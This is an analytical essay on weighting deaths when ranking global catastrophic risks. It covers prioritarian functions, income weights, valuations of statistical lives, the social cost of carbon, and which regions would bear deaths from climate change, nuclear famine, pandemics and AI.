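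One could also justify a small K without counting future lives, by valuing what present people want to outlast them, such as science, art and their families. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the loss of human progress was among the strongest reasons people gave for thinking extinction bad. But no calculation shows whether the end of all art and science is as bad as 1 billion deaths or 10 billion, and the ranking of the risks depends on the answer.

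People who are unsure which view is right might average across the views, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Someone who gives the total view, with a K of 92 billion, a 7% chance of being correct and strict person-affecting views a 93% chance gets an average K of 6.4 billion, just enough to put AI first. This method favors whichever theory produces the largest numbers, and it assumes that a death is equally bad under each theory. Many philosophers doubt that such a common scale exists.

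## Giving more weight to people who are worse off

Jonas gives more weight to a death among the very poor than to a death among the rich, whereas the scores so far count them equally. Prioritarianism is the best-known theory behind weights like his, but it does not automatically support them, because a person who is badly off may also lose less by dying.

Where a utilitarian simply adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, a prioritarian first converts each person's well-being, w, with a function g and then adds up the results:

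Value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, g must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being always makes an outcome better, and strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root meets both conditions. Raising one person from 16 units to 25 adds one point, and so does raising another from 100 to 121, so nine units for the worse-off person count as much as 21 for the better-off person.

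Applied work often uses a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which the parameter γ sets the strength of the priority:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or the logarithm of w when γ is 1

When γ is 0, this is utilitarianism. When γ is 0.5, it ranks outcomes the same way as using the square root of each person's lifetime well-being. Suppose Ana's lifetime well-being is twice Ben's. A small gain to Ana counts 71% as much as the same gain to Ben when γ is 0.5, half as much when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

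Which of two options ranks higher can depend on the value of γ. In Nagel's example of the two children, Parfit gave the healthy child 25 units in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the ill child 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city. Taking the square root of each number before adding still gives the suburb the higher total. The city ranks higher only when γ is above about 1.9, so a prioritarian who uses a lower value makes the same choice as a utilitarian.

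Giving priority to the worse off is also different from valuing equality. Parfit compared prioritarians' concern to the effect of altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Prioritarians likewise care about how badly off people are in absolute terms. The difference matters for catastrophes because human extinction would end all inequality, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that extinction would be better in one respect. Parfit called this kind of problem the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they see nothing good in a loss that benefits nobody.

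The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks prioritarians are wrong to ignore how people compare with others. He imagines space travelers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if the planet's inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even if their absolute level is the same. A prioritarian can answer that the minerals do equal good in both cases, and that the only difference is that when the inhabitants are the best off, the travelers have reason to regret that the asteroid cannot go to someone who needs it more.

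Some theories give the worst off absolute priority, which is much harder to defend. Suppose thousands of people have a serious chronic illness, and one of them also gets headaches, which makes him slightly worse off than the rest. A pill could either cure everyone else or stop his headaches from getting a little worse. Absolute priority would require using the pill for his headaches.

### How priority changes the weight of a death

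Suppose a 20-year-old who would have lived to 65 dies, and so does a 50-year-old who would have lived to 80. If each year of life is worth one unit, the first death counts as a loss of 45 units and the second as a loss of 30, a ratio of 1.5. If the value of a life is instead the square root of its length in years, the younger person's death counts as a loss of √65 − √20, or 3.59, and the older person's as √80 − √50, or 1.87. The ratio rises to 1.9 because the younger person has a much shorter life.

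The second comparison in the table is between two people who die at 30 instead of 70. One is poor, and each year of that person's life is worth half as much as a year of the other's.

| γ | Weight of the death at 20, relative to the death at 50 | Weight of the poorer person's death, relative to the richer person's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2 |

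Giving any priority to the worse off increases the relative weight of the death at 20. But the poorer person's death still counts for less than the richer person's unless γ is at least 1. The poorer person has a stronger claim to each unit of well-being but loses only half as many units, and when the priority is weak, the smaller loss outweighs the stronger claim. The problem is worse for utilitarians, who count the poorer person's death as only half as bad.

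Jonas therefore needs more than general sympathy for prioritarianism. He could argue for a γ above 1, or point out that poor people often die younger. He could also deny that a poor person's years are worth so much less, since income is only part of a good life. If two people die at the same age and lose the same number of equally good years, their deaths count equally at every γ.

### Valuing deaths in money

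In cost-benefit analysis, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is higher for richer people, because they can pay more to reduce a risk. If the VSL is 100 times a person's annual income, preventing the death of someone who earns $60,000 is worth $6 million, while for someone who earns $3,000 it is worth $300,000. An analyst who adds up these amounts counts the richer person's death 20 times as much, even without meaning to give anyone extra weight.

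Income weights offset this by making a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person:

Weight on a dollar = (reference income / person's income)^η

When the exponent η is 1, the poorer person's dollars count 20 times as much, which cancels the difference in VSL. With a higher exponent, the poorer person's death counts for more than the richer person's.

| Exponent η | Weight of the poorer person's death, relative to the richer person's |
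|---|---|
| 0 (no income weights) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 |

Analysts often use one average VSL for everyone, as Shulman and Thornley did when they valued each American life at $7 million. This is itself a distributional choice, because it ranks deaths as weights with an exponent of 1 would, while leaving costs unweighted.

Averaging the VSLs and weighting by income can give different answers when poor people have to pay for their own safety. Suppose a vaccine program costs $1 million for each life it saves among people who earn $3,000. At the average of the two VSLs, $3.15 million, the program is worthwhile whoever pays. With an exponent of 1 and $60,000 as the reference income, each life saved is worth $6 million, so the program is still worthwhile if people who earn $60,000 pay for it. If the people it protects have to pay, the cost counts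 as $20 million and the program fails. The weighted answer is better, because they would give up only $300,000 for each life saved and need the rest of the money for other things.

Income weights can rest on two separate ideas. An extra $1,000 usually improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, so even a utilitarian has a reason to use weights. A prioritarian can add that well-being itself matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British finance ministry, separate these ideas in a model of consumption over time and show that their exponents can be added together. If the first idea justifies an exponent of 1.25 and the second adds 0.25, the total is 1.5.

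If an exponent of 1.5 reflects only the first idea, a dollar would do 89 times as much for the person who earns $3,000 as for the one who earns $60,000. Since the poorer person would pay a twentieth as much to avoid the same risk, dying would have to take 4.5 times as much well-being from that person. This is hard to believe if both would lose 40 years. The VSL may rise faster than income, however. If it rose with income to the power of 1.5, an exponent of 1.5 would make the two deaths equal. The case for counting a poorer person's death more than a richer person's therefore depends largely on priority, or on poorer people dying younger, rather than on money doing more for the poor.

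### Income weights and the cost of carbon

Climate economists have used income weights to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency put this at $190 in December 2023, without income weights. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) recalculated it in one of the agency's models with an exponent of 1.4 and US income as the reference, which gives a country with a third of US income a weight of nearly 5. The weights made the cost almost eight times as high. The weighted cost ranged from $400 to more than $1,300 a tonne, depending on the discount rate for future well-being.

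With an exponent between 1 and 1.5, the weights multiply the cost of carbon by roughly 4 to 10, and with an exponent of 2, by more than 25. However, economists usually use the same exponent to discount harm to future people, who are likely to be richer. As the exponent rises from zero, the cost of carbon therefore falls at first, then rises again as the greater weight on poor countries becomes more important.

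Multiplying climate change's 83 million expected deaths by eight would be a mistake unless the other risks were weighted in the same way. The factor is so large partly because the reference income is the US median, which is above the 90th percentile of world incomes, so almost everyone else gets a weight above 1. With a reference income of about 23% of the US level, the weighted and unweighted costs would be the same. Prest and colleagues explain that the reference, like a unit of measurement, cannot change a decision as long as all costs and benefits use the same one. Deaths in poor countries from nuclear war or a pandemic would therefore need the same weights as deaths there from heat.

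These estimates also give each country a single weight, so they leave out inequality within countries. More detailed weights would probably raise the cost further. *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* adds that many people do not get richer when average income grows. Discounting harm to them as if they did understates climate damage.

### What official guidance says

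The exponent of 1.4 came from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the US government's instructions for analyzing regulations. The circular allowed but did not require agencies to use income weights. An agency that used them had to apply them to all costs and benefits, and could present the weighted figures either as its main result or alongside the unweighted ones. The Trump administration withdrew this version in 2025 and restored the one from 2003. According to the Cato Institute, a separate order told agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations.

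Britain still uses income weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) calculates a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. It first adjusts incomes for household size and makeup. An extra pound counts as about £2.46 for a group with half the median income and 41 pence for a group with twice the median. Officials must also show the unweighted result, so ministers can see what difference the weights make.

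Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lowering this exponent to 1.25 and using the same value for discounting, where the Treasury currently uses 1. They acknowledge that inequality between people differs from inequality between generations, and propose a single exponent mainly for simplicity. Their recommendations are not Treasury policy.

Germany goes further than Britain by weighting harm around the world relative to German incomes in its official social cost of carbon. The British formula compares groups with the national median, so it cannot be used directly to compare a death in Chad with a death in Japan.

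### A limit on the weights

To rank global risks, it helps to scale the weights so that they average 1 across the world's population. Human extinction then still counts as 8 billion deaths, and K is still measured in average deaths.

If no group has a negative weight, this scaling limits a group's multiplier to at most 1 / s, where s is the group's share of the world population. The multiplier is the group's original weight, w, divided by the average weight, which is the sum of s × w over all groups. That average is at least as large as the group's own contribution, s × w, so the multiplier cannot exceed w / (s × w), which is 1 / s.

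The table starts with weights of 4, 2 and 1, which average 2.02.

| Income group | Share of world population | Original weight | Multiplier | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 4 | 1.98 | 11.1 |
| Middle | 75% | 2 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| High | 16% | 1 | 0.50 | 6.25 |

A death in the low-income group counts four times as much as one in the high-income group, close to the ratio of 4.5 that an exponent of 1.5 gives for incomes of $3,000 and $60,000. But it counts only about twice as much as an average death, because three quarters of people are in the middle group and their weight largely determines the average. A risk that mostly kills people in the middle group can therefore gain little from any set of weights.

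If all climate deaths fell in the low-income group, these weights would raise climate change's score from 83 million to 164 million. The highest possible multiplier, which gives no weight to anyone outside the group, would raise it to 922 million. Even then, AI would rank above climate change on the superforecasters' odds if K were more than about 225 billion, assuming AI's victims were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the world population.

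A smaller group can have a larger multiplier, up to 100 for the poorest 1% of people. But everyone's multipliers add up to 8 billion, so however steep the weights are, an event that kills some of today's population can't count for more than 8 billion average deaths, not including K.

Scaling also changes the meaning of the earlier famine example, in which doubling the weight on poorer people's deaths raised the break-even K from 12 billion to 20 billion. That example measured K in deaths of richer people. The average person had a weight of 1.875, so 20 billion deaths of richer people are equivalent to 10.7 billion average deaths. Measured in average deaths, priority to the poor lowered the break-even K from 12 billion to 10.7 billion, because the famine's victims were less often poor than the world population was.

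### Future people and the size of K

A consistent prioritarian gives less weight to future people if they will be better off. At 1.5% growth a year, incomes would triple by 2100, and someone in the position of today's $3,000 earner would make $9,000. With an exponent of 1.5, that person's death would count 2.6 times as much as the death of someone who earns $60,000 today, down from 4.5 times. This reduces the advantage that income weights give to climate change, because most of its projected deaths come late in the century.

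Catastrophes can have the opposite effect, since they may leave survivors much poorer than people are today. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a lower discount rate for projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that help most when society is in severe decline. They suggest 1.5% a year for the first 30 years, compared with 3% for ordinary projects. A benefit of £100 in 30 years would then be worth £64 today instead of £41.

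Giving priority to the worse off also affects K, but only if one applies it to people who might never exist. Parfit thought that prioritarianism could not be used to compare outcomes with different people in them, so on his view K has to come from other principles.

Total prioritarianism applies the function g to every life ever lived. In the village example, illness prevents 90 future lives of 100 units of well-being each, and an early death cuts a life from 80 units to 40. If g is the square root, each future life adds 10 points and each early death costs √80 − √40, or 2.62. The lost future is therefore as bad as 344 early deaths, compared with 225 on the total utilitarian view. Giving priority to the worse off raises K because a new life includes the first few units, which count the most, while an early death takes away only later ones.

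The table also shows a version with a critical level of 60, in which a new life adds g(100) − g(60).

| γ | K for the village, total prioritarianism | K for the village, critical level of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 344 | 77 |
| 0.9 | about 1,370 | 68 |
| 1 | No finite value | 66 |
| 2 | No finite value | 48 |

Without a critical level, K grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the function gives enormous weight to well-being close to zero. With a critical level, stronger priority for the worse off lowers K. Someone who wants a γ above 1 to give extra weight to deaths among the poor can use this function to compare existence with nonexistence only if they set a critical level above zero. Total prioritarianism also makes the Repugnant Conclusion worse, because the huge population can be better even if its total well-being is lower.

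Lives not worth living need a different function, since the square root of a negative number is not a real number. One option is g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/50). A life at −50 subtracts 1.72 points while a life at +50 adds only 0.63, so it takes about 2.7 good lives to make up for one equally bad life. Suppose all future lives are at one of these two levels. A total utilitarian thinks the future is good if fewer than half the lives are bad, but a prioritarian using this function requires fewer than 27%. If 30% were bad, K would be positive for the utilitarian and negative for the prioritarian.

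The proportion of bad lives therefore matters even more to prioritarians than to utilitarians, and nobody knows what it will be. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) describes Parfit's attempt to judge whether the good in humanity's future will outweigh the suffering. Parfit leaned towards yes, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

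### Judging prospects or final outcomes

A prioritarian can give priority to people whose prospects are poor or to people who end up badly off, a choice that arises only when losses are uncertain.

Suppose a coin toss will give either Carlie or Dave a life worth 80 units of well-being and the other a life worth 20, so each has an expected well-being of 50. Alternatively, both could have 49 for certain. If the option with the highest expected well-being is best for a person, both should prefer the coin toss. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being thinks that 49 for each is better than 80 for one and 20 for the other, whichever way the coin lands.

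The "ex ante" method applies g to each person's expected well-being, so it ranks the coin toss higher. The "ex post" method applies g to each person's well-being in each outcome and then averages over the outcomes, so it ranks the certain 49 higher. If g is the square root, the ex post method ranks any certain level above 45 higher than the coin toss.

Another method, a compromise, finds the level of well-being that would be equally good as each outcome if everyone had it, and then averages those levels across outcomes. The level for 80 and 20 is 45, so this method also ranks the certain 49 higher. But if the coin decided whether Carlie and Dave both got 80 or both got 20, the average would be 50, and the method would rank the toss higher, as Carlie and Dave would.

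| Method | Prefers an option that turns out better whatever happens | Prefers an option that improves everyone's prospects | Can ignore people whom the choice does not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Equal-level average | Yes | Only sure to when everyone shares the same fate | No |

The example of Carlie and Dave shows that no prioritarian method can satisfy both of the first two conditions. The last column shows a serious practical problem for the compromise. Someone choosing between two policies might need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were, even though neither policy could affect them.

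How much a death counts depends on whether priority is based on people's prospects (ex ante) or on how their lives turn out (ex post). Suppose the 20-year-old and the 50-year-old from the earlier example each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying. Ex ante, the risk slightly lowers the expected length of two fairly long lives, and the younger person's risk counts 1.7 times as much as the older person's. Ex post, it counts 1.9 times as much, because the person who dies at 20 turns out to be one of the worst off. A young victim in a rich country can therefore get high priority ex post even if their prospects were excellent.

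### The objections of Otsuka and Voorhoeve, and of Ord

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that ex post prioritarians go wrong when only one person's interests are at stake. In one example, Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment before she knows which it will be. The table gives her well-being in each case.

| Treatment | If the impairment is severe | If the impairment is slight | Expected well-being | Average of the square roots |
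|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

The treatment for the slight impairment gives Anandi the higher expected well-being. The ex post method recommends the other treatment, although nobody else would benefit from it.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve then change the case so that Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and a doctor can treat only one of them. The prioritarian calculation is the same as before, but now two people have competing claims, and Bernard can complain that he would be much worse off than Chimwala. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians treat a conflict between people as if it were a risk faced by one person.

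Some prioritarians reply that their theory applies only to conflicts between people, so Anandi should do what is best for her. Parfit proposed combining the ex ante and ex post methods. Others accept the result and argue that helping Anandi is more urgent in the possible future where she is worse off. One can also deny that the treatment for the slight impairment is better for her. If it is reasonable for her to be cautious about her own well-being, she may prefer the option that protects her from the worst result. If the right amount of caution matches the function g exactly, the ex post method never goes against anyone's prospects.

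Prioritarians can respond to the second objection by saying that their theory is built on competing claims. The doctor weighs Bernard's claim against Chimwala's, and Bernard's is stronger because he starts at a lower level. This reply answers the charge that prioritarians ignore the difference between people, but it does not explain why Anandi should get the same recommendation when she has no rival, whereas limiting the theory to conflicts does.

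Toby Ord argued in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (2015) that the theory can recommend an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and worsens everyone's prospects. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether two people both get 80 or both get 20. In an alternative option, one gets 50 and the other 44, and the coin decides who gets which. This option lowers each person's expected well-being from 50 to 47 and introduces inequality. But it raises the average square root from 6.71 to 6.85, so the ex post method recommends it.

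A prioritarian can reply that the change removes a 50% chance that both people end up at 20 and ensures that neither falls below 44. They can add that reducing inequality was never the aim. This defense is reasonable for someone who thinks people should be cautious, but it is much weaker if both people understand the odds and want to take the gamble. The ex ante method and the equal-level average both avoid the problem by choosing the gamble.

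These objections matter most for risks that everyone shares, such as extinction, where people have a common interest in the best gamble. An ex post prioritarian could reject a technology with a small chance of disaster even if it improved the prospects of every person alive. The objections are much weaker when interests conflict, for example when a government can protect either a rich city or a poor one. They are therefore a good reason to avoid the ex post method for shared risks, but not to stop giving priority to worse-off groups.

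### Which values have support

Most of the evidence concerns the exponent for money. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* collect estimates of it from several kinds of behavior and opinion.

| Evidence | Exponent |
|---|---|
| British tax rates, if they aim to impose an equal sacrifice on everyone | 1.5 |
| How people's life satisfaction changes with income | 1.3 |
| How British consumption responds to interest rates | 1.6 |
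| How much insurance British people buy | 2.2 |
| Survey of economists | Median 1, average 1.35 |
| Survey of philosophers | Median 1.25 |
| Governments' decisions about foreign aid | Sometimes below 1 |

Tax rates are the most direct evidence about what a society thinks is fair, but governments also set them to raise revenue and win elections. Insurance purchases show how people treat risks to themselves, but are a poor guide to how they would divide money among others. The figures from foreign aid may be low because governments care less about foreigners, rather than because money does little for the poor. Freeman and Groom consider values from 1 to 1.5 plausible.

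A thought experiment helps to test these numbers. Suppose a government takes money from one person and gives it to another with half the income, but some of the money is lost. With an exponent of 1, the transfer is worthwhile if less than 50% is lost. The limit is 58% with an exponent of 1.25, 65% with 1.5 and 75% with 2. Someone who would stop the transfer when 60% is lost should use an exponent of about 1.3.

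There is no similar body of evidence for γ, because nobody can observe lifetime well-being or how society trades it between people. The same test can still help if one imagines transferring well-being instead of money. If one life is twice as good as the other, a person who thinks the transfer should lose at most 50% has a γ of 1. This judgment is harder than the one about money, because well-being already reflects that money does more for the poor. A γ of 2 would mean taking four units of well-being from a good life, and losing three of them, to add one unit to a life half as good, which few people would accept.

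For deaths, an exponent near 1 is easier to defend than one near 1.5. If the VSL is proportional to income, an exponent of 1 requires only that richer and poorer people's deaths count equally. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 roughly match an exponent of 1.5. They are useful for testing how much giving priority to worse-off people could change the ranking, but they are close to the most that the evidence can support.

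## Which regions would bear the deaths

If a risk killed people in every income group at the same rate, income weights would leave its score unchanged, because the multipliers average 1. The weights can change the ranking only if some risks mostly kill poorer people and others mostly kill richer ones. The evidence on which income groups would bear the deaths is fairly good for heat, partial for nuclear war and pandemics, and almost absent for AI.

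### Deaths from heat

Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs*, studied how death rates vary with temperature in 40 countries that hold 38% of the world's population. They let the effect of temperature depend on income and local climate so they could estimate it for places without data. Their projections cover 24,378 regions, each about the size of a US county.

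Both very cold and very hot days raise death rates, especially among people over 64. If emissions stay high, Carleton and colleagues project 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the century, or 5.8 million a year in a population of 8 billion. Bressler's projection for 2100 is similar, at 4.6 million. The uncertainty is large, though, with the middle half of Carleton and colleagues' estimates running from 6 to 101 per 100,000.

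The global average combines increases in the death rate in some places with decreases in others. In Accra, Ghana, the death rate rises by 17% because of more very hot days. In Berlin it falls by 15% because winters become milder. Income also affects death rates, since richer people can pay for protection such as air conditioning. Rich countries therefore bear much of the harm as spending, which a death count omits, while poor countries bear more of it as deaths.

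The projections are least certain for the regions that matter most here. The estimated increase in death rates among people over 64 from one more day at 35°C is about 50% larger in regions without mortality data than in regions with them. This estimate comes from comparing different places, so something other than income or climate could explain part of the gap.

The running example assigns 30% of climate deaths to low-income countries, 65% to middle-income countries and 5% to high-income countries. Given the populations of these groups, someone in a low-income country would be about 11 times as likely to die from climate change as someone in a high-income country. These shares illustrate the pattern that Carleton and colleagues found, but they are not measurements.

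The high-income share could be negative. Suppose warming kills 30 million people in low-income countries and 63 million in middle-income countries but prevents 10 million deaths in high-income countries. The net toll is still 83 million, but the weighted score is 117 million instead of the 105 million that the illustrative shares give. The 10 million prevented deaths lower the score by only 5 million, because each has a multiplier of 0.50.

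### Famine after a nuclear war

Most deaths from a large nuclear war might occur in countries that no bomb had hit. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes simulations by climate scientist Lili Xia's team in which nuclear winter causes crops to fail worldwide. *Extinction of the human species* gives the team's estimated death tolls as over 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion for one between Russia and the United States. The NATO countries and Russia have about 1.1 billion people, so at least three quarters of the 5 billion deaths would have to occur elsewhere.

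Wealth does not reliably predict who would starve. According to *Nuclear war could spark global famine*, the United Kingdom would lose more of its food than India, which is closer to the equator. France would do relatively well after a smaller war because, if trade stopped, it could eat the large amount of food it now exports. Australians would live mainly on wheat, which grows fairly well in cooler weather, and would avoid starvation even in the severe scenarios.

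New Zealand is also far from any likely target, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that the country's current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed all its citizens. New Zealand would have to grow more of these crops, raise others in greenhouses or the warmest areas, or rely on livestock that eat frost-resistant grass.

Jehn and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large-scale cyberattacks and several other hazards. For events that block sunlight, they favor islands in the Southern Hemisphere, where no country has nuclear weapons and the ocean moderates the cooling. North of 25°N, deeper frost could damage most piped water systems. The documents name Australia as resilient more often than any other country. However, the reviewers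 included a factor or country after a single mention, so these counts partly reflect which places researchers chose to study. ScienceAlert quotes the reviewers' warning that even Australia depends on trade for fuel, medicine and fertilizer.

The scientific dispute over nuclear winter therefore affects estimates of where people would die. Reisner and colleagues, whose simulations put less soot into the atmosphere than Xia's, expect milder effects on the climate. If they are right, a larger share of the deaths would be in the countries under attack. Those countries would include many rich ones in a war between Russia and NATO, but none in a war between India and Pakistan.

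For nuclear catastrophes that leave survivors, the running example puts 5% of deaths in low-income countries, 65% in middle-income countries and 30% in high-income countries. If 2 billion people die, 600 million of them are in high-income countries, nearly half of those countries' population. The same shares would be impossible if 5 billion people died, because high-income countries have only 1.28 billion people, who could account for at most 26% of the deaths.

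### Pandemics

The worst modern pandemic, the influenza of 1918–20, killed people in poor countries at much higher rates than people in rich ones. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Christopher Murray and colleagues (2006) used death records to calculate how far the death rate rose above normal in each country. The increases differed by a factor of more than 30, and income explained much of the difference. From this relationship, they estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries.

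Covid followed a different pattern. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people than expected had died in 2020 and 2021. Low-income countries had 4% of these deaths, middle-income countries 81% and high-income countries 15%. The low-income share is less than half those countries' share of the world's population. One reason is that low-income countries have young populations and Covid mostly killed old people, whereas the 1918 virus killed many young adults. Another may be that some deaths went uncounted, because many poor countries register deaths incompletely and estimates for them rely heavily on models.

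Income weights lower the score for pandemics if deaths are distributed as they were in Covid, and raise it if they are distributed as they were in 1918. The simulation from Madhav and colleagues implies 185 million deaths. With Covid's shares, these get a weighted score of 177 million. A rough version of the 1918 pattern, with 4% of deaths in high-income countries and the rest divided between the other two groups by population, gives 198 million. Both changes are under 10%, far less than the uncertainty about the number of deaths.

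Factors other than income also protected people from Covid. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, although islands generally scored worse on the Global Health Security Index, a rating of countries' preparedness for epidemics. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000.

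### AI

No comparable regional estimate exists for AI catastrophes that leave survivors. The closest substitutes are indicators of how well a country could cope. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes such indicators for harms from advanced AI and illustrates them with Australia. Australia ranks fifth in the world for health system capacity on the Global Health Security Index, but it has only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Such indicators can help a government find its weak points, but they cannot be turned into death rates. The experience of islands during Covid is also a reason not to rely heavily on the index.

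Which regions lost the most people in an AI catastrophe would depend on how it happened. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the regional pattern of deaths might resemble that of other pandemics. A cyberattack that destroyed power grids and supply chains could be worse for industrialized countries, since Jehn and colleagues expect regions that use few manufactured farm inputs to keep producing about as much food as before. If AI started a nuclear war, the pattern would depend partly on latitude and food trade. Because the likelihood of each scenario is unknown, the least arbitrary assumption is that each region's share of deaths would match its share of the world's population.

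Extinction is simpler, because everyone dies. The shares are then exactly those of the world's population, and the weights have no effect.

### The regional step in the running example

The table applies the multipliers of 1.98, 0.99 and 0.50 from the income weights to the superforecasters' odds. Scores are in millions of average deaths, and K is zero. The shares apply only to deaths in outcomes with survivors.

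| Risk | Low-income share | Middle-income share | High-income share | Score without weights | Score with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 30% | 65% | 5% | 83 | 105 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5% | 65% | 30% | 84 | 76 |
| AI | 9% | 75% | 16% | 65 | 65 |
| Engineered pathogens | 9% | 75% | 16% | 17 | 17 |

For nuclear weapons, the shares give an average multiplier of 0.89, which lowers expected deaths from catastrophes with survivors from 78.5 million to 70 million. Adding the 5.9 million expected deaths from extinction, which are not weighted, brings the total to 76 million.

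Climate change and nuclear weapons were practically tied before weighting, but the weights put climate change 29 million ahead. Reproducing Jonas's full ranking also requires a score for pandemics of all kinds. If large natural pandemics are only as frequent as the superforecasters thought, all pandemics together score between 79 and 88 million, depending on whether their deaths follow the Covid or the 1918 pattern. The ranking then matches Jonas's, with climate change first, followed by pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. With the larger pandemic toll from the simulation, pandemics come first.

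Climate change stays ahead of nuclear weapons only if it kills more than about 60 million people. If Bressler's high-emissions and low-emissions scenarios are equally likely, climate change has an expected toll of 46 million deaths and a weighted score of 58 million, which puts it below AI. With the experts' probabilities, the weights don't change the ranking: AI scores 420 million, nuclear weapons 177 million, engineered pathogens 120 million and climate change 105 million.

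The nuclear shares are the easiest to dispute, because they are based on a war that mostly hits rich countries. Suppose a war in South Asia had 15% of its deaths in low-income countries, 80% in middle-income countries and 5% in high-income countries. If such wars accounted for about half of the expected nuclear deaths, the weights would leave the nuclear score at 84 million.

We can put limits on the effect of the weights without knowing where people would die. A small death toll could fall entirely on one income group, but a toll larger than that group's population must include people from other groups. The table shows the lowest possible average multiplier, which assumes that the richest people die first, and the highest, which assumes that the poorest do.

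| Deaths | Lowest average multiplier | Highest average multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 billion | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 billion | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 |

If AI catastrophes that leave survivors kill 2 billion people, AI's score is between 54 and 78 million, whatever the regional pattern of deaths. The nuclear score is between 59 and 112 million. Better regional evidence could therefore put AI above nuclear weapons, but AI could exceed climate change's 105 million only if the weights or death tolls also changed. Engineered pathogens score at most 22 million, so they stay last.

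Income groups are also a crude way to divide the world. The Global Governance Forum's *Putting Risk on the Agenda* links low income with greater exposure to catastrophic risks, mainly because of weak governance and too little investment in people's health and skills. But it finds large differences between countries with similar economies. A poor country with a competent government or a mild climate could lose far fewer people than other countries with similar incomes.

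### Poverty, responsibility and having a say

People who think climate change is worse because it kills the poor may mean that the victims are worse off to begin with, that they did little to cause the warming, or that they have little say in how much other countries emit. Only the victims' low well-being is a prioritarian reason to give their deaths more weight.

Each of these reasons can fail while the others still hold. If people in Accra became as well off as people in Berlin, a prioritarian would stop giving them extra weight, but they still would not have caused the warming. If Ghana had burned as much coal per person as Germany, its people would have a weaker complaint about other countries' emissions, but they might still be as poor as they are now. And if they had freely agreed to accept some warming in return for payment, they could not object that nobody had asked them.

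Weighting deaths by responsibility also requires a different formula. A prioritarian weight depends on how well a person's life goes, so it is the same under every risk. A responsibility weight depends on the risk as well as the person. An American killed in a war that America started and an American killed by a natural pandemic might have had equally good lives, but America helped to cause only the war. The weight w(g) would therefore have to become w(g, r), with a separate value for each risk r.

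If deaths count for more when the victims did not create the danger, a large share of nuclear deaths would get the extra weight, so this change would not always favor climate change. Ghana and Brazil have no nuclear weapons, and the famine simulations imply that most victims of a war between Russia and the United States would live in countries that took no part in it. AI would raise the same issue, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems.

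It is harder to decide whether victims of natural pandemics should get extra weight, because hardly any of them created the danger, but often nobody else did either. Giving it to all of them would treat bad luck as an injustice, while withholding it would make a death from influenza count for less than an otherwise identical death from heat.

Suppose two women of the same age, equally poor and equally healthy until this week, are dying in a hospital in Accra, one because of a heat wave that warming made more likely and the other of malaria. Neither death seems worse for anyone than the other. But countries that emitted a great deal have a special duty to the woman dying of heat, which they could partly meet by paying for cooling or medical care. Responsibility is therefore a better guide to who should pay for protection than to which risk is worse.

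One can coherently hold that wrongful deaths are worse than others, just as most people think a murder is worse than a fatal accident. But this view must apply to rich victims as well. A Londoner killed in an unprovoked nuclear attack has been wronged at least as clearly as someone who dies in a heat wave.

Similar questions arise when victims have no say in the decisions that endanger them. A rich New Zealander has almost no influence over whether Russia and the United States go to war, while a poor American can vote. Children cannot vote anywhere, and people born after 2050 have no say in today's emissions. These are strong reasons to give more people a part in decisions, but they do not show that a death is worse the less influence the victim had.

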